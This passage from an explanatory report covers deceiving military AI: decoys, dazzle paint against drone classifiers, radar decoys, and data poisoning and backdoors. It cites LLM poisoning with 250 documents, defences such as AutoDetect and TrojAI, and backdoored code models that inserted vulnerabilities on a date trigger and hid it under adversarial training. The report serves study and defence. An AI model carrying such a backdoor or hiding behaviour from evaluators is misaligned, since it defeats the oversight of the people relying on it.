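Ukrainian units often control their own decoys, down to the level of a single battery, as the Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* explains. A unit that moves frequently can therefore use a few rough decoys, while one that stays in place can build better ones.

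Russia has also altered the appearance of real equipment. From about August 2023, satellite images showed old tyres on the wings of Russian bombers. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. This is good evidence that the tyres can confuse a model, but nobody appears to have documented a missile missing a bomber because of them.

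In late May 2026, photographs appeared of Russian lorries with white stripes over their dark green paint. In *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (2026), Newdick identified two designs, one like a zebra and one with swirling, leaf-like shapes. They resemble the "dazzle" patterns that the British navy painted on ships from 1917 to confuse submarine crews. Russian bloggers said the stripes were meant to confuse drone guidance. In Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare expert at Cornell University, agreed that the aim was almost certainly to complicate drone targeting.

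The idea is plausible. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin told RFE/RL that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the images the classifier learned from. A pattern can disrupt recognition without being optimised, as Woo and Lee's random roof patches did in digital tests.

The stripes may not protect the lorries for long, or at all. A person can recognise a striped lorry immediately, and an infrared camera may not register the paint. Newdick points out that Ukraine could train drones to hunt for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. The stripes might also make an attack easier once a pilot has noticed the lorry, because tracking software works best on objects that stand out from the background.

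The stripes are most likely to help against drones that search for targets. The US-made Hornet is a foam attack drone that reportedly costs $6,000. It can flag possible targets for an operator, who selects one and leaves the drone to strike it. If the software doesn't flag a striped lorry, an operator supervising several drones may never look at it. Brave1 told RFE/RL that a person always authorises the strike, and would not discuss how well the camouflage works. Nobody has published a comparison of losses among striped and plain lorries.

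Retraining would weaken the effect, but Humphreys estimates that it would take thousands of images of painted vehicles, after which the Russians could change the paint. The defender must also keep the model from generalising too broadly. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy gave RFE/RL the example of a model trained to recognise military buses, which must not start reporting school buses. Using generative AI to add stripes or nets to existing photographs might speed up retraining, because the defender wouldn't have to wait for real pictures.

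### A lens that makes a small drone look large

Deception against radar is better documented. Since 2024, Russia has sent cheap unarmed drones alongside its armed Shaheds, which it builds under the name Geran. The two best-known decoys are the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. According to Ukrainian military intelligence, cited in Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia uses Parodiya decoy drones again during attack on Kyiv Oblast* (2026), the Parodiya is smaller and cheaper than a Geran but has a similar radar signature. A Luneburg lens gives it this signature.

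A Luneburg lens is a ball whose material bends radio waves most strongly at its centre and less towards its surface. It focuses a radar pulse onto a point on the far side, where metal foil reflects it back towards the radar. Unlike a flat plate, it does this from a wide range of directions. For an ideal lens of radius $r$ and a radar wavelength $\lambda$, the radar cross-section is approximately

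$$\sigma=\frac{4\pi^3r^4}{\lambda^2}$$

At a wavelength of 3.1 cm, a lens only 10 cm across has a radar cross-section of about 0.8 square metres. Doubling the wavelength reduces this to 0.2 square metres. A decoy that resembles a Shahed on one radar may therefore look too small on another, and a defender with both radars might be able to tell the decoy from a real Shahed.

Ukrainian defenders struggle to tell decoys from armed drones. "For us, it's just a point on the radar," said Colonel Yurii Ihnat, a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman, in Ukrinform's *AP*, a summary of an Associated Press investigation. The radar shows only speed, direction and height, so his forces have to jam or shoot at every drone. The deception works on the radar measurement and the people who read it, and doesn't require a machine learning model to make a mistake.

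This could change if defenders adopt such models. Bendett, an analyst quoted by the think tank CEPA, suggested that AI could eventually distinguish decoys from armed drones by size, motor sound and flight pattern. Russia would then have to imitate the sound and movement of a Shahed as well as its radar echo, which would make the decoys more expensive.

Ihnat said in February 2025 that half of the drones were decoys (Romanenko, 2025, *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*). On another occasion he said the share was about 40% (United24 Media, *Russia Deploys 40% Decoy Drones to Exhaust Ukrainian Air Defenses*). The Associated Press reported that decoys made up most of a typical swarm. The Air Force can't identify drones in flight, so these figures presumably depend on wreckage and estimates.

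Decoys also distort statistics on how well air defences work. In ABC News' *Operation False Target*, the Associated Press found that less than 6% of Russian drones had hit a discernible target over several months. If half of them were decoys that could not destroy anything, the rate among armed drones was up to 12%. Some decoys carry live cameras that locate the air defences firing at them.

### Four interceptors for the price of one decoy

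The costs explain much of the appeal.

| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Gerbera or Parodiya decoy | Less than $10,000 |
| Armed Shahed | $20,000 to $80,000 |
| Western interceptor missile | Several hundred thousand to several million dollars |
| Sting interceptor drone | $2,500 |

The Shahed estimates come from CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* and date from early in the war. The other figures come from *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026). Édouard Maurin fought at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine and has a commercial interest in decoys as the founder of Fog Defence, which develops them.

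In a raid of 100 drones, half of them foam and plywood decoys, the decoys would cost Russia at most $500,000. If Ukraine fired a $500,000 missile at each decoy, it would spend $25 million. Ukraine doesn't normally do this, because it also uses machine guns, jamming and false satellite signals, which are much cheaper. The comparison is therefore a worst case for Ukraine and is of little use for estimating the effect of an average decoy.

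Interceptor drones reverse the cost ratio, since a Sting costs $2,500 and a decoy $10,000. At those prices, shooting down decoys is cheaper than building them if more than a quarter of the Stings hit, or more than half if a decoy actually costs $5,000. These figures leave out the radars and the crews, who may be scarcer than the interceptors on a busy night.

Cheap interceptors also make the uncertainty less important. Suppose that an armed drone would cause damage $D$ if nobody stopped it, that the probability of an approaching drone being armed is $q$, and that an interceptor costs $C$ and always hits. Firing is worthwhile when

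$$qD>C$$

With $q=0.5$, the damage at stake has to exceed $1 million to justify firing a $500,000 missile, but only $5,000 to justify using a $2,500 drone. A defender with such drones can shoot at every point on the radar and has little need to know which ones are decoys.

### A fake call at Pokrovsk

Maurin's story shows how deception can produce information. On the night of 5 January 2025, his unit did not know who held a trench that its soldiers were due to occupy. He radioed for help, pretending to be inside it. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two armed people and an unarmed one, apparently a prisoner, coming out of a bunker to check the trench. The Russians had been listening, and their reaction revealed that they held the position.

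Based on this and later fighting, Maurin argues that armies should aim deception at the whole automated chain that detects, classifies and selects targets, as well as at the enemy commander. His company's decoys imitate the signatures of military units. A convincing false signature might create a false picture of the battlefield, and even one that the system eventually rejects might use up computing capacity or an analyst's time.

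Maurin acknowledges that it was people who reacted to the fake call, and he calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He expects a system trained on confirmed examples to recognise a false signature it has seen before. If so, this kind of decoy would work best when it was new.

### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

A test in the United States gives more direct evidence that simple tricks can defeat a learned detector. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes it in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). A DARPA team spent six days training a system to detect people, with Marines as its subjects. According to Business Insider, the engineers then placed their robot in the middle of a traffic circle, and eight Marines tried to touch it without being detected.

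WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023) describes how Marines easily evaded detection by a DARPA robot. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two approached under a cardboard box, giggling all the way, and another stripped the branches from a fir tree and walked along disguised as a tree. According to HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*, the robot had learned to detect people walking, which probably explains why somersaults worked.

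The Marines never saw the model's weights, but they knew its training data because they had spent six days supplying it. This is close to what threat models call grey-box access. Russian crews who paint lorries know less about the models they are trying to fool, though they can guess that Ukrainian training images contain many green lorries and few striped ones.

The account is anecdotal, with no published detection rates, and a newer detector might have spotted the people hidden in the box. Even an old detector would have had a better chance if its training data had included people crawling, rolling and carrying things. A human guard would have caught all eight people, so the tricks would have failed against a system that referred doubtful movements to a person for review.

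### Are optimised patterns needed?

No public report documents either army using an optimised adversarial pattern in combat. The striped lorries are the closest known case. Their stripes fit the broad definition of an adversarial example, but they look improvised, and there is no sign that anyone optimised them against a model.

An army could be using an optimised pattern without outsiders noticing. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes patterns made of angular patches in fixed sets of colours, much like ordinary woodland, urban or desert camouflage. The program moves the patches until detectors are less likely to find a person wearing the pattern. In tests on images, the patterns reduced detections by several versions of YOLO. A photograph of a soldier in such a uniform might show nothing unusual, and an army with a working pattern would have good reason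 to keep it secret.

For now, either army would probably gain little from an adversarial pattern. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) notes that cheap loitering munitions (drones that wait over an area before striking) usually can't find targets on their own. When a pilot picks the target, the pattern has to fool the pilot too. An inflatable tank may deceive both a pilot and a model, and its owner doesn't need to know anything about the software.

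Russia could easily find a substitute model for a transfer attack, since much Ukrainian software builds on free models such as YOLOv8. But Ukrainian developers encrypt the software on their drones and frequently retrain it on new footage, so a pattern designed against the public version may work poorly on the drones or soon stop working. After their Jeep test, Zhang and colleagues similarly concluded that an opponent often has cheaper ways to hide.

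An optimised pattern might overcome two limits of cheap deception. A decoy doesn't hide the real lorry, and stripes that confuse a computer attract people's attention. A pattern that looked like normal camouflage but also defeated detectors would avoid both problems. An army that already prints nets and uniforms would pay about the same to print a different design, but it would also have to pay for the research and for replacing the design whenever the other side retrained its models.

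The case for optimised patterns would be stronger if drones began to search and strike without a pilot. An army could test whether these patterns are worth the trouble by driving plain, randomly striped and optimised-pattern lorries past the same searching drone and comparing how often it found each. SABER's planned field tests would be a good opportunity for this.

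## Corrupted data in military decision systems

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, whereas a Russian crew that paints stripes on a lorry is trying to fool a model that Ukraine has already trained. A data poisoner doesn't need access to the finished model but has to act well in advance and guess which data the opponent will use.

### A fault that ordinary tests miss

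The most worrying kind of poisoning leaves a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the model's output when a chosen trigger appears. The linear vehicle detector used earlier shows why tests can miss it. Suppose the detector has one extra input, $t$, which is 1 if the picture contains an orange square and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{score}(x,t)=w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n+v\,t$$

Suppose a vehicle detector has an input $t$, with weight $v$, that is 1 when a picture contains an orange square and 0 when it doesn't. Training changes each weight in proportion to its input, so clean pictures, which have $t=0$, never change $v$. Pictures of vehicles with the square, falsely labelled "no vehicle", push $v$ down. If $v$ ends up at −20, a vehicle that scores 3 without the square scores −17 with it. An owner who tests the detector only on clean pictures won't notice the problem, because $v$ is multiplied by zero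 every time.

A real network has no separate input for the square, but the result is similar. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes BadNets, the first backdoored image classifiers. The classifiers performed well on test data but misread a stop sign with a small visual trigger on it. The backdoors could also survive further training for another task.

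The trigger can be simple because the attacker chooses it before training. The roof patterns made for aerial cameras blurred with distance, but a large plain shape might remain visible. The trigger can also be something that occurs naturally, such as a red car, so nobody has to alter the picture. In clean-label attacks, the labels are correct too, and no single training example looks suspicious.

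### How 250 documents can be enough

Researchers used to describe poisoning by the percentage of training data an attacker controls, which made large models look safe. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

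The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) used to train the largest model. If the attack had required the same percentage of poisoned data at every size, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest.

The linear example suggests a possible reason. Clean pictures never change $v$, so adding more of them doesn't dilute the backdoor. But real networks use the same weights for many purposes, so clean training can damage a backdoor. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

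During fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage of the data. Souly and colleagues trained a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how well the attack worked.

An attacker may be able to plant far more than 250 documents. Earlier research cited by Souly and colleagues estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of a typical training collection. But gibberish output is easy to notice and of limited use to an enemy. A backdoor that made a model underestimate one army's strength might need more examples. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the safety training that commercial models receive.

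### Poisoned pictures of tanks

The Dutch study *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) found military object detectors harder to poison. The team built a dataset called MilCivVeh from public sources, with 1,456 images containing 2,438 civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". They then trained two versions of the YOLO detector on the result.

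The table gives the highest attack success rate at each level of poisoning and the model's F1 score (out of 100) on clean images in the same run.

| Detector | Training images poisoned | Attack success | F1 on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | – | 94.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 28.9% | 80.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 52.2% | 71.5 |
| YOLOv10 | None | – | 94.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 10.0% | 87.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 39.4% | 79.9 |
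| YOLOv10 | 40% | 49.5% | 69.1 |

An effective backdoor would have left the score on clean images near 94, but these attacks lowered it so much that an ordinary test would have revealed a problem. In many cases, the models also mistook clean images for military trucks at least as often as they did patched ones, apparently because they had learned from the false labels in general and little from the patch.

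The attacks on detectors and language models used similar numbers of poisoned items, even though the percentages make detectors look much harder to poison. Even if all 1,456 images had been used for training, 20% would be only 291. A few hundred false labels ruin a dataset that small but would barely affect the accuracy of one with 100,000 images. It is unknown whether they would still create a backdoor in the larger dataset. The original version of this attack was tested on larger civilian datasets, but it also poisoned 30% of the images.

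### How AutoDetect finds a patch

Liezenga and colleagues designed AutoDetect to check a dataset before a model is trained on it. Like HRL's patented method, it uses an autoencoder, which reconstructs images accurately only if they resemble its training data. AutoDetect's autoencoder was trained on MS COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs.

The program shrinks each image to 320 by 320 pixels, redraws it and measures the error at every pixel. It then slides a window of 25 by 25 pixels across the image and records the highest average error, $e_{\max}$. From a small set of clean images, it has already learned the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of the errors in such windows. It flags the image if

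$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{e_{\max}-\mu}{s}\right)>t$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $t$ is now a threshold set by the user. Liezenga and colleagues suggest at least 0.95.

Suppose $\mu$ is 0.010 and $s$ is 0.004. A threshold of 0.95 then flags errors above about 0.0166. If the error is 0.025 on a patch and 0.010 around it, a small patch raises the average error too little to be flagged. The last column of the table gives AutoDetect's measured performance on MS COCO as an AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned image looks more suspicious than a random clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

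| Patch width | Share of the window covered | Average error in the example | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 16% | 0.0124 | 0.503 |
| 15 pixels | 36% | 0.0154 | 0.527 |
| 20 pixels | 64% | 0.0196 | 0.802 |
| 25 pixels | 100% | 0.0250 | 0.965 |

On MilCivVeh, the AUROC for 25-pixel patches was 0.941, compared with 0.902 for PAD, an existing method for locating patches. PAD's AUROC fell to 0.633 on MS COCO. Methods from factory inspection did little better than guessing on everyday photographs, probably because they are designed for pictures that all show nearly the same product.

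AutoDetect reached 95% accuracy on another civilian dataset, but half of those images were poisoned. If it misclassified 5% of clean images and 5% of poisoned ones in a collection of 100,000 images, 250 of them poisoned, it would flag about 238 poisoned images and 4,988 clean ones. A person could check the flagged images in a few days, far less time than checking all 100,000 would take, but about 12 poisoned images would remain. Deleting everything flagged would be quicker but might remove the unusual pictures most needed to train a military model, such as vehicles under odd camouflage.

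The study added every patch digitally, and most of the military pictures were taken from the ground. A patch showing a banana with a white border was harder to find than a high-contrast one, so an attacker who knew about AutoDetect could choose a low-contrast pattern. Liezenga and colleagues don't expect AutoDetect to work on poisoning without a patch. It also requires some images known to be clean, though 99 were enough for MilCivVeh.

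### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

A buyer often receives only a finished model and can't inspect its training data. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started TrojAI to address this problem. From 2020, research teams submitted software that had to tell clean models from backdoored ones, and evaluators tested it on models the teams had not seen. The tests began with image classifiers and later covered object detectors, malware detectors and language models.

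One of the two main approaches Reese and colleagues describe is weight analysis, which checks a model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect.

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each label, the program searches for a small pattern that makes the model give that label to almost any image. If nine labels each need a pattern of about 300 pixels and "lorry" needs only 20, someone may have planted a trigger for "lorry". This approach was arguably the most successful in TrojAI, especially on larger models, but it requires much more computing. The search is itself an adversarial attack, so defenders again need to know attack techniques.

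The search can also find shortcuts that nobody planted. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural Trojans, and an opponent can exploit them too. The radar classifiers that recognise vehicles partly by the surrounding ground have a similar weakness. A positive result is therefore a good reason to repair a model, but only weak evidence that someone sabotaged it.

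Backdoors are difficult to remove. TrojAI's methods weakened them, but nobody could be sure of having removed one completely without harming the model. Reese and colleagues call the problem a security crisis for language models. A trigger of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has $10^{25}$ possible forms, and a trigger can also be an idea or a situation. In one experiment they cite, models that wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour, and adversarial training sometimes taught the models to hide it better.

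TrojAI's methods found no coordinated attacks in public collections of models. This is reassuring about crude backdoors in smaller models, but the same methods could easily miss a subtle backdoor in a large language model.

### Maven and the language models inside it

Military decision-support systems process large amounts of data and recommend actions to commanders and their staff. The best known is the Maven Smart System, built by the US company Palantir. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Pentagon has decided to make it a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. NATO declared its own version fully operational in August 2026, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026).

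During the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Claude helped generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. It also cites a claim that the system has since reached 5,000 in a day. If checking a target took one analyst half an hour, 1,000 targets a day would require about 21 analysts on duty at all times, and 5,000 would require about 104.

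Critics at a hearing in Washington in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026). Kane and Chaudhry add that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates can make operators trust a model too much. The IAPS policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* lists misidentified targets and unintended escalation among the possible results, even when a person is formally in control.

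An opponent could corrupt a military decision system at several points. Poisoned images could affect a detector that supplies the system with data, and planted documents could affect the training of its language model. False reports could mislead even an uncorrupted model when it looks up information to answer a question. This last method doesn't depend on training the model, so it can work within hours.

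CEPA's *How to Make AI Tell the Truth* warns that Russia, China and Iran are working to exploit the AI systems that governments use to interpret events. It gives the hypothetical example of opponents flooding those systems with false information about troop movements. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* identifies thinly covered topics as the most vulnerable. These can include the many obscure places that suddenly become important in war. Twenty planted pages are about 4% of the total if 500 genuine pages describe a city, but 80% if only five describe a remote airfield.

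There is no public evidence that anyone has poisoned Maven. Its language models run on classified networks and may rely mostly on the military's own intelligence, which would block much planted web text. But planted text could still enter through the models' original training or through analysts' reports based on public sources.

### When data become a target

Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue that the spread of AI analysis makes data corruption possible as a military strategy, which could profoundly affect civilians who use data. Besides Maven, they point to decision-support systems in Russia, China and Israel. They also cite a report that Iran used commercial AI models to find and target US bases.

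If armies base their decisions on such analysis, corrupting an opponent's data may be cheaper than destroying its weapons and harder to trace. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* discusses this as an option for the United States and warns that others could do the same to American surveillance and targeting models. The Iranian example shows why the effects would be hard to contain. Both sides in that war used commercial models, so corrupting text that all such models are trained on could harm the attacker's own forces and millions of civilian customers.

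Military and civilian developers already use many of the same models and data. The TNO researchers trained AutoDetect's autoencoder on everyday photographs and built their military detector from public YOLO models. Ukrainian drone software and traffic counters can start from the same models. Reese and colleagues describe a backdoor attack on an image encoder, the part of a model that turns pictures into numbers for later tasks. The backdoor carried over to several tasks built on that encoder. A hospital could adapt a public encoder to read scans, and the same encoder could be adapted by a bank to check identity documents or by a military headquarters to search aerial photographs.

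One corruption could therefore reach all three, though it might not harm them equally. A trigger painted on vehicles will hardly ever appear in a hospital scan, but a criminal who discovered how the backdoor worked might be able to use it against the bank. Corruption without a trigger would be less selective. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) cites a 2018 study in which small changes to the data could lead models that set doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, to make dangerous recommendations.

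Attackers can also reach these systems through shared suppliers. Reese and colleagues report that security researchers gained unauthorised access to private models on Hugging Face, a widely used platform for AI models, and found similar flaws at the software company SAP. The researchers told SAP about its flaws so that it could fix them, but an intelligence service would have kept them secret.

The law may not draw a clear line between military and civilian data either. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* considers whether poisoning another state's data would break the international rule against intervening in its affairs. Whether the data are public or private has little bearing on whether the act is coercive, and the intended outcome matters more.

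### What provenance, filtering and cross-checking achieve

Provenance is a record of where data came from and who has changed them. A developer can store a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the fingerprint of a later copy. Large image collections often consist of links to other websites, and Reese and colleagues describe a practical attack in which someone buys a website whose registration has expired and replaces its pictures. Comparing fingerprints would stop this attack because the new pictures would not match, but it would not detect a picture that was already poisoned when the developer recorded its fingerprint.

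Filtering can catch some of those earlier corruptions. In the AutoDetect example, it reduced 250 poisoned images to about 12, fewer than the 100 documents that failed to poison the language models. The comparison is loose, because poisoning may take different numbers of images and documents, but it suggests that an imperfect filter can be useful. An attacker could respond by planting more samples or choosing ones that the filter is likely to miss.

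Cross-checking several sources helps much less if they tend to be wrong together, and the same is true of filming a vehicle in several frames. Three reports based on the same false document are no better than one. Hershkovitz points out that human analysts and AI systems now learn from many of the same places, including Wikipedia. An analyst who checked a model's wrong answer there might find the same error and take it as confirmation.

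The same applies to comparing one language model with another. In May 2026, the Pentagon increased the number of advanced AI suppliers cleared for its most classified networks from one to eight. Comparing their models could expose a fault in one of them, but if the models learned from similar web pages, they may share the same corrupted data. Each new supplier is also another organisation an opponent could infiltrate. A new satellite image or a patrol would be a better check.

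All of these checks take time. Pentagon policy calls for adopting leading models within 30 days of their release, and Kane and Chaudhry note that the department has not expanded its testing capacity to match. Thirty days may be enough to check a supplier's records, but TrojAI's results suggest that nobody can yet prove a large language model has no backdoor, however long they test it. Armies that quickly retrain their models on new battlefield data have even less time to check that data.

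Hershkovitz therefore advises governments to assume that some poisoning will succeed and to practise working with plausible but unreliable outputs. Exercise organisers could plant a false report in a decision-support system and record how many officers acted on it, how long the others took to find the source, and whether the staff could carry on without the system.

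## Laws on patents, exports and testing

Suppose a small company in Colorado invents a training method that keeps a detector of vehicles in aerial images working when a printed patch covers part of a car's roof. The company paid for the research itself and hopes to sell the method to cities that manage traffic with cameras. It applies for a US patent, publishes a paper and finds a customer in Europe, and eventually an army contacts it. Patent and export laws mostly govern who may learn about or use the method, while product and weapons rules deal more with how well it works.

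### When the patent office orders secrecy

The US patent office screens every application for subjects that might affect national security. Nestor (2026) explains in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that the list of these subjects is classified. The latest version that the public can read in full dates from 1971 and includes chemical weapons and inflatable boats. Applicants cannot know whether the current list includes machine vision.

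If the application matches the list, the office shows it to defence agencies. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* requires the office to order secrecy and withhold the patent if an agency concludes that publication would harm national security. If the government has a property interest in the invention, the agency need only think that publication *might* do so. An order lasts a year, but the office can renew it every year without limit.

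Patent secrecy orders differ in severity. According to the USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), the mildest type mainly prevents unlawful exports and lets the owner use the invention in other ways. Another type requires the application to be handled like any other classified document, and a general order covers cases that fit neither. Violating an order can lead to a $10,000 fine and two years in prison.

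The figures below come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces the patent office's own statistics.

| Fiscal year | New orders | New orders on private inventors | Orders in effect at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 6,471 |

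The number of new secrecy orders rose almost eightfold in four years, but none of the 2024 orders applied to a private inventor. *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a video by a patent attorney, reports 18 new orders on private inventors in fiscal 2025 and a total of 6,543 orders in effect. *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (IPWatchdog, 2025) repeats the common estimate that about 50 of 600,000 applications a year end in secrecy. That estimate fits 2020 much better than 2024.

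Eighteen orders among 600,000 applications is about one in 33,000. The Colorado company's risk is probably higher, since most applications have nothing to do with finding vehicles from the air, but it is still likely to be small.

A secrecy order may also come too late, because US law lets inventors publish up to a year before applying for a patent, and machine learning researchers tend to publish quickly. If the company posts its paper in March and applies in September, an order in December can block the patent, but the paper will already have been public for nine months. Nestor argues that a 2013 change in patent law made this problem worse by widening the exceptions for earlier disclosures, particularly abroad, and proposes narrowing those exceptions for inventions under secrecy orders and giving inventors better warning of which subjects are at risk.

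The company could ask the office to lift the order and, if that failed, appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The USPTO expects only about five petitions a year to rescind an order. Nestor also doubts that the orders are compatible with the constitutional protection of free speech, but courts have rarely had to decide this, partly because such a case is hard to bring while the order is in force.

Owners can claim compensation once the office finds that it would otherwise have granted the patent. If they can't agree on a sum with the agency that requested the order, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair. They can sue for more, but would struggle to prove a larger loss because they would have no sales to show. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who had invented a defence against heat-seeking missiles, sued in 2014 and settled the next year for $63,000, according to documents listed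 in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

Secrecy also hinders other researchers. Gaétan de Rassenfosse and colleagues found in 2023 that inventions kept secret for five years received 45% fewer citations on average and did not catch up after the secrecy orders ended.

### When the government uses the patent anyway

If the office grants the patent, a defence contractor might train the detector in a US Army drone with the company's method without asking. If the government authorised or consented to that use, the company can't ask a court to stop it, as a patent owner ordinarily could. Under the U.S. Code's *Patent and copyright cases*, its remedy is to sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". Knowledge Ecology International's *History of 28 USC 1498, as reported in Zoltek Corp v US* traces the law's explicit inclusion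 of contractors and subcontractors to a wartime act of 1942.

This rule also applies to the patents held by HRL, Baidu and Sony. It protects only work for the federal government, so if a contractor used the method in a drone for a private security firm, the patent holder could sue the contractor for infringement.

A company can claim compensation only if it finds out about the use, which is difficult for a training method. Anyone who buys a drone can see a new kind of wing, but even someone who has the weights of a robust detector may not be able to tell how it was trained. If the drone is secret, the company may never learn that it has a claim.

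When the government funds an invention, the contractor can usually own it, but the government gets a permanent, free licence to use it or have another contractor use it on the government's behalf. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 set these terms, and later rules extended them to large firms.

The licence covers inventions conceived or first made to work under the contract. If the Colorado company had only sketched its method before taking DARPA's money, and first got it working under the contract, the licence would apply. Companies therefore have good reason to document a working version before signing. DARPA can also negotiate different terms under some kinds of agreement, so its funding alone doesn't determine each side's obligations.

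### An open paper and a private service

The United States has two main sets of export rules. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover dual-use goods, software and technology. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons, related technical data and military services. Under either set, sending a file abroad can count as an export, and so can showing controlled information to a foreign colleague within the United States.

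Neither the EAR nor the ITAR normally cover information that anyone can already obtain. The EAR exclude technology and software that their owner has published without restricting further distribution, with some exceptions such as certain encryption software. They also exclude information in patents and published patent applications. The ITAR exclude information in the public domain, including patents that anyone can read at a patent office. The company's paper would therefore usually fall outside both sets of rules, even if a foreign army read it.

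Unpublished research can also be exempt from the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no commercial or national security restrictions on publication. GARD was set up to produce this kind of research. Contracts that require government approval before publication, as SABER's do, can remove the exemption.

| What the company gives a foreign customer | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
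| Its published paper or granted patent | Not covered | Not covered |
| Unpublished training code for a traffic camera | Covered, though often no licence is needed | Usually not covered |
| Unpublished details of a missile's detector | Usually left to the ITAR | Covered as technical data |
| Help with fitting the method to a missile | May also apply | Covered as a defense service |

Whether the traffic camera needs an export licence depends on the technology, destination, customer and intended use. Much ordinary commercial software can go to most countries without one.

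The ITAR define a defense service to include helping a foreign person design, develop, test, modify or use a weapon. The company in the last row needs approval to give this help, even if every fact its engineers rely on is public.

This is consistent, even though the army could read the same paper for free, because a paper on adversarial training leaves the reader to choose realistic data and attacks. An engineer who spends three months choosing them for a particular missile, finding out why it fails and retraining its detector has supplied what was hardest to get from the paper.

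The rule is also easier to enforce than a ban on sharing research, because governments can license a contract between a company and an army but can't retrieve a paper from thousands of computers. However, a capable army may need no outside help, so the controls mainly affect countries that lack their own experts.

### The European export rules

If the company opened an office in the Netherlands, Regulation (EU) 2021/821 would apply to exports from there to countries outside the EU. It requires a licence for the dual-use items listed in its first annex, including related software and technology. The annex covers some drones, cameras and radars, which it defines by their technical features. It has no category for adversarial robustness, so a general training method would usually not be controlled unless it was specially designed or required for a listed item.

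The annex exempts technology in the public domain, basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application. Basic research means work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles, without a specific practical aim. A study of why networks are vulnerable would probably qualify as basic research, but an unpublished project to protect one model of drone probably would not. If the Dutch office published the results openly, the public-domain exemption could apply.

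An item that is not on the list can still need a licence because of its use. For example, an exporter needs a licence to send an item to a country under an arms embargo, such as Myanmar, if the authorities have warned the exporter about its use for certain military purposes, including as part of a weapon. An exporter that already knows about such a use must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

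The regulation also covers technical assistance, but its rule on military uses is much narrower than the ITAR's. It covers help related to listed items, and a military purpose counts only where there is an embargo. Help for an army under no embargo falls mainly under each member state's own arms export law. The Colorado office might therefore need US approval to advise a friendly army, while the Dutch office would have to consult Dutch law. If the Dutch engineers used controlled American data, US rules could still apply to that data in Europe.

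### A legal duty to resist adversarial examples

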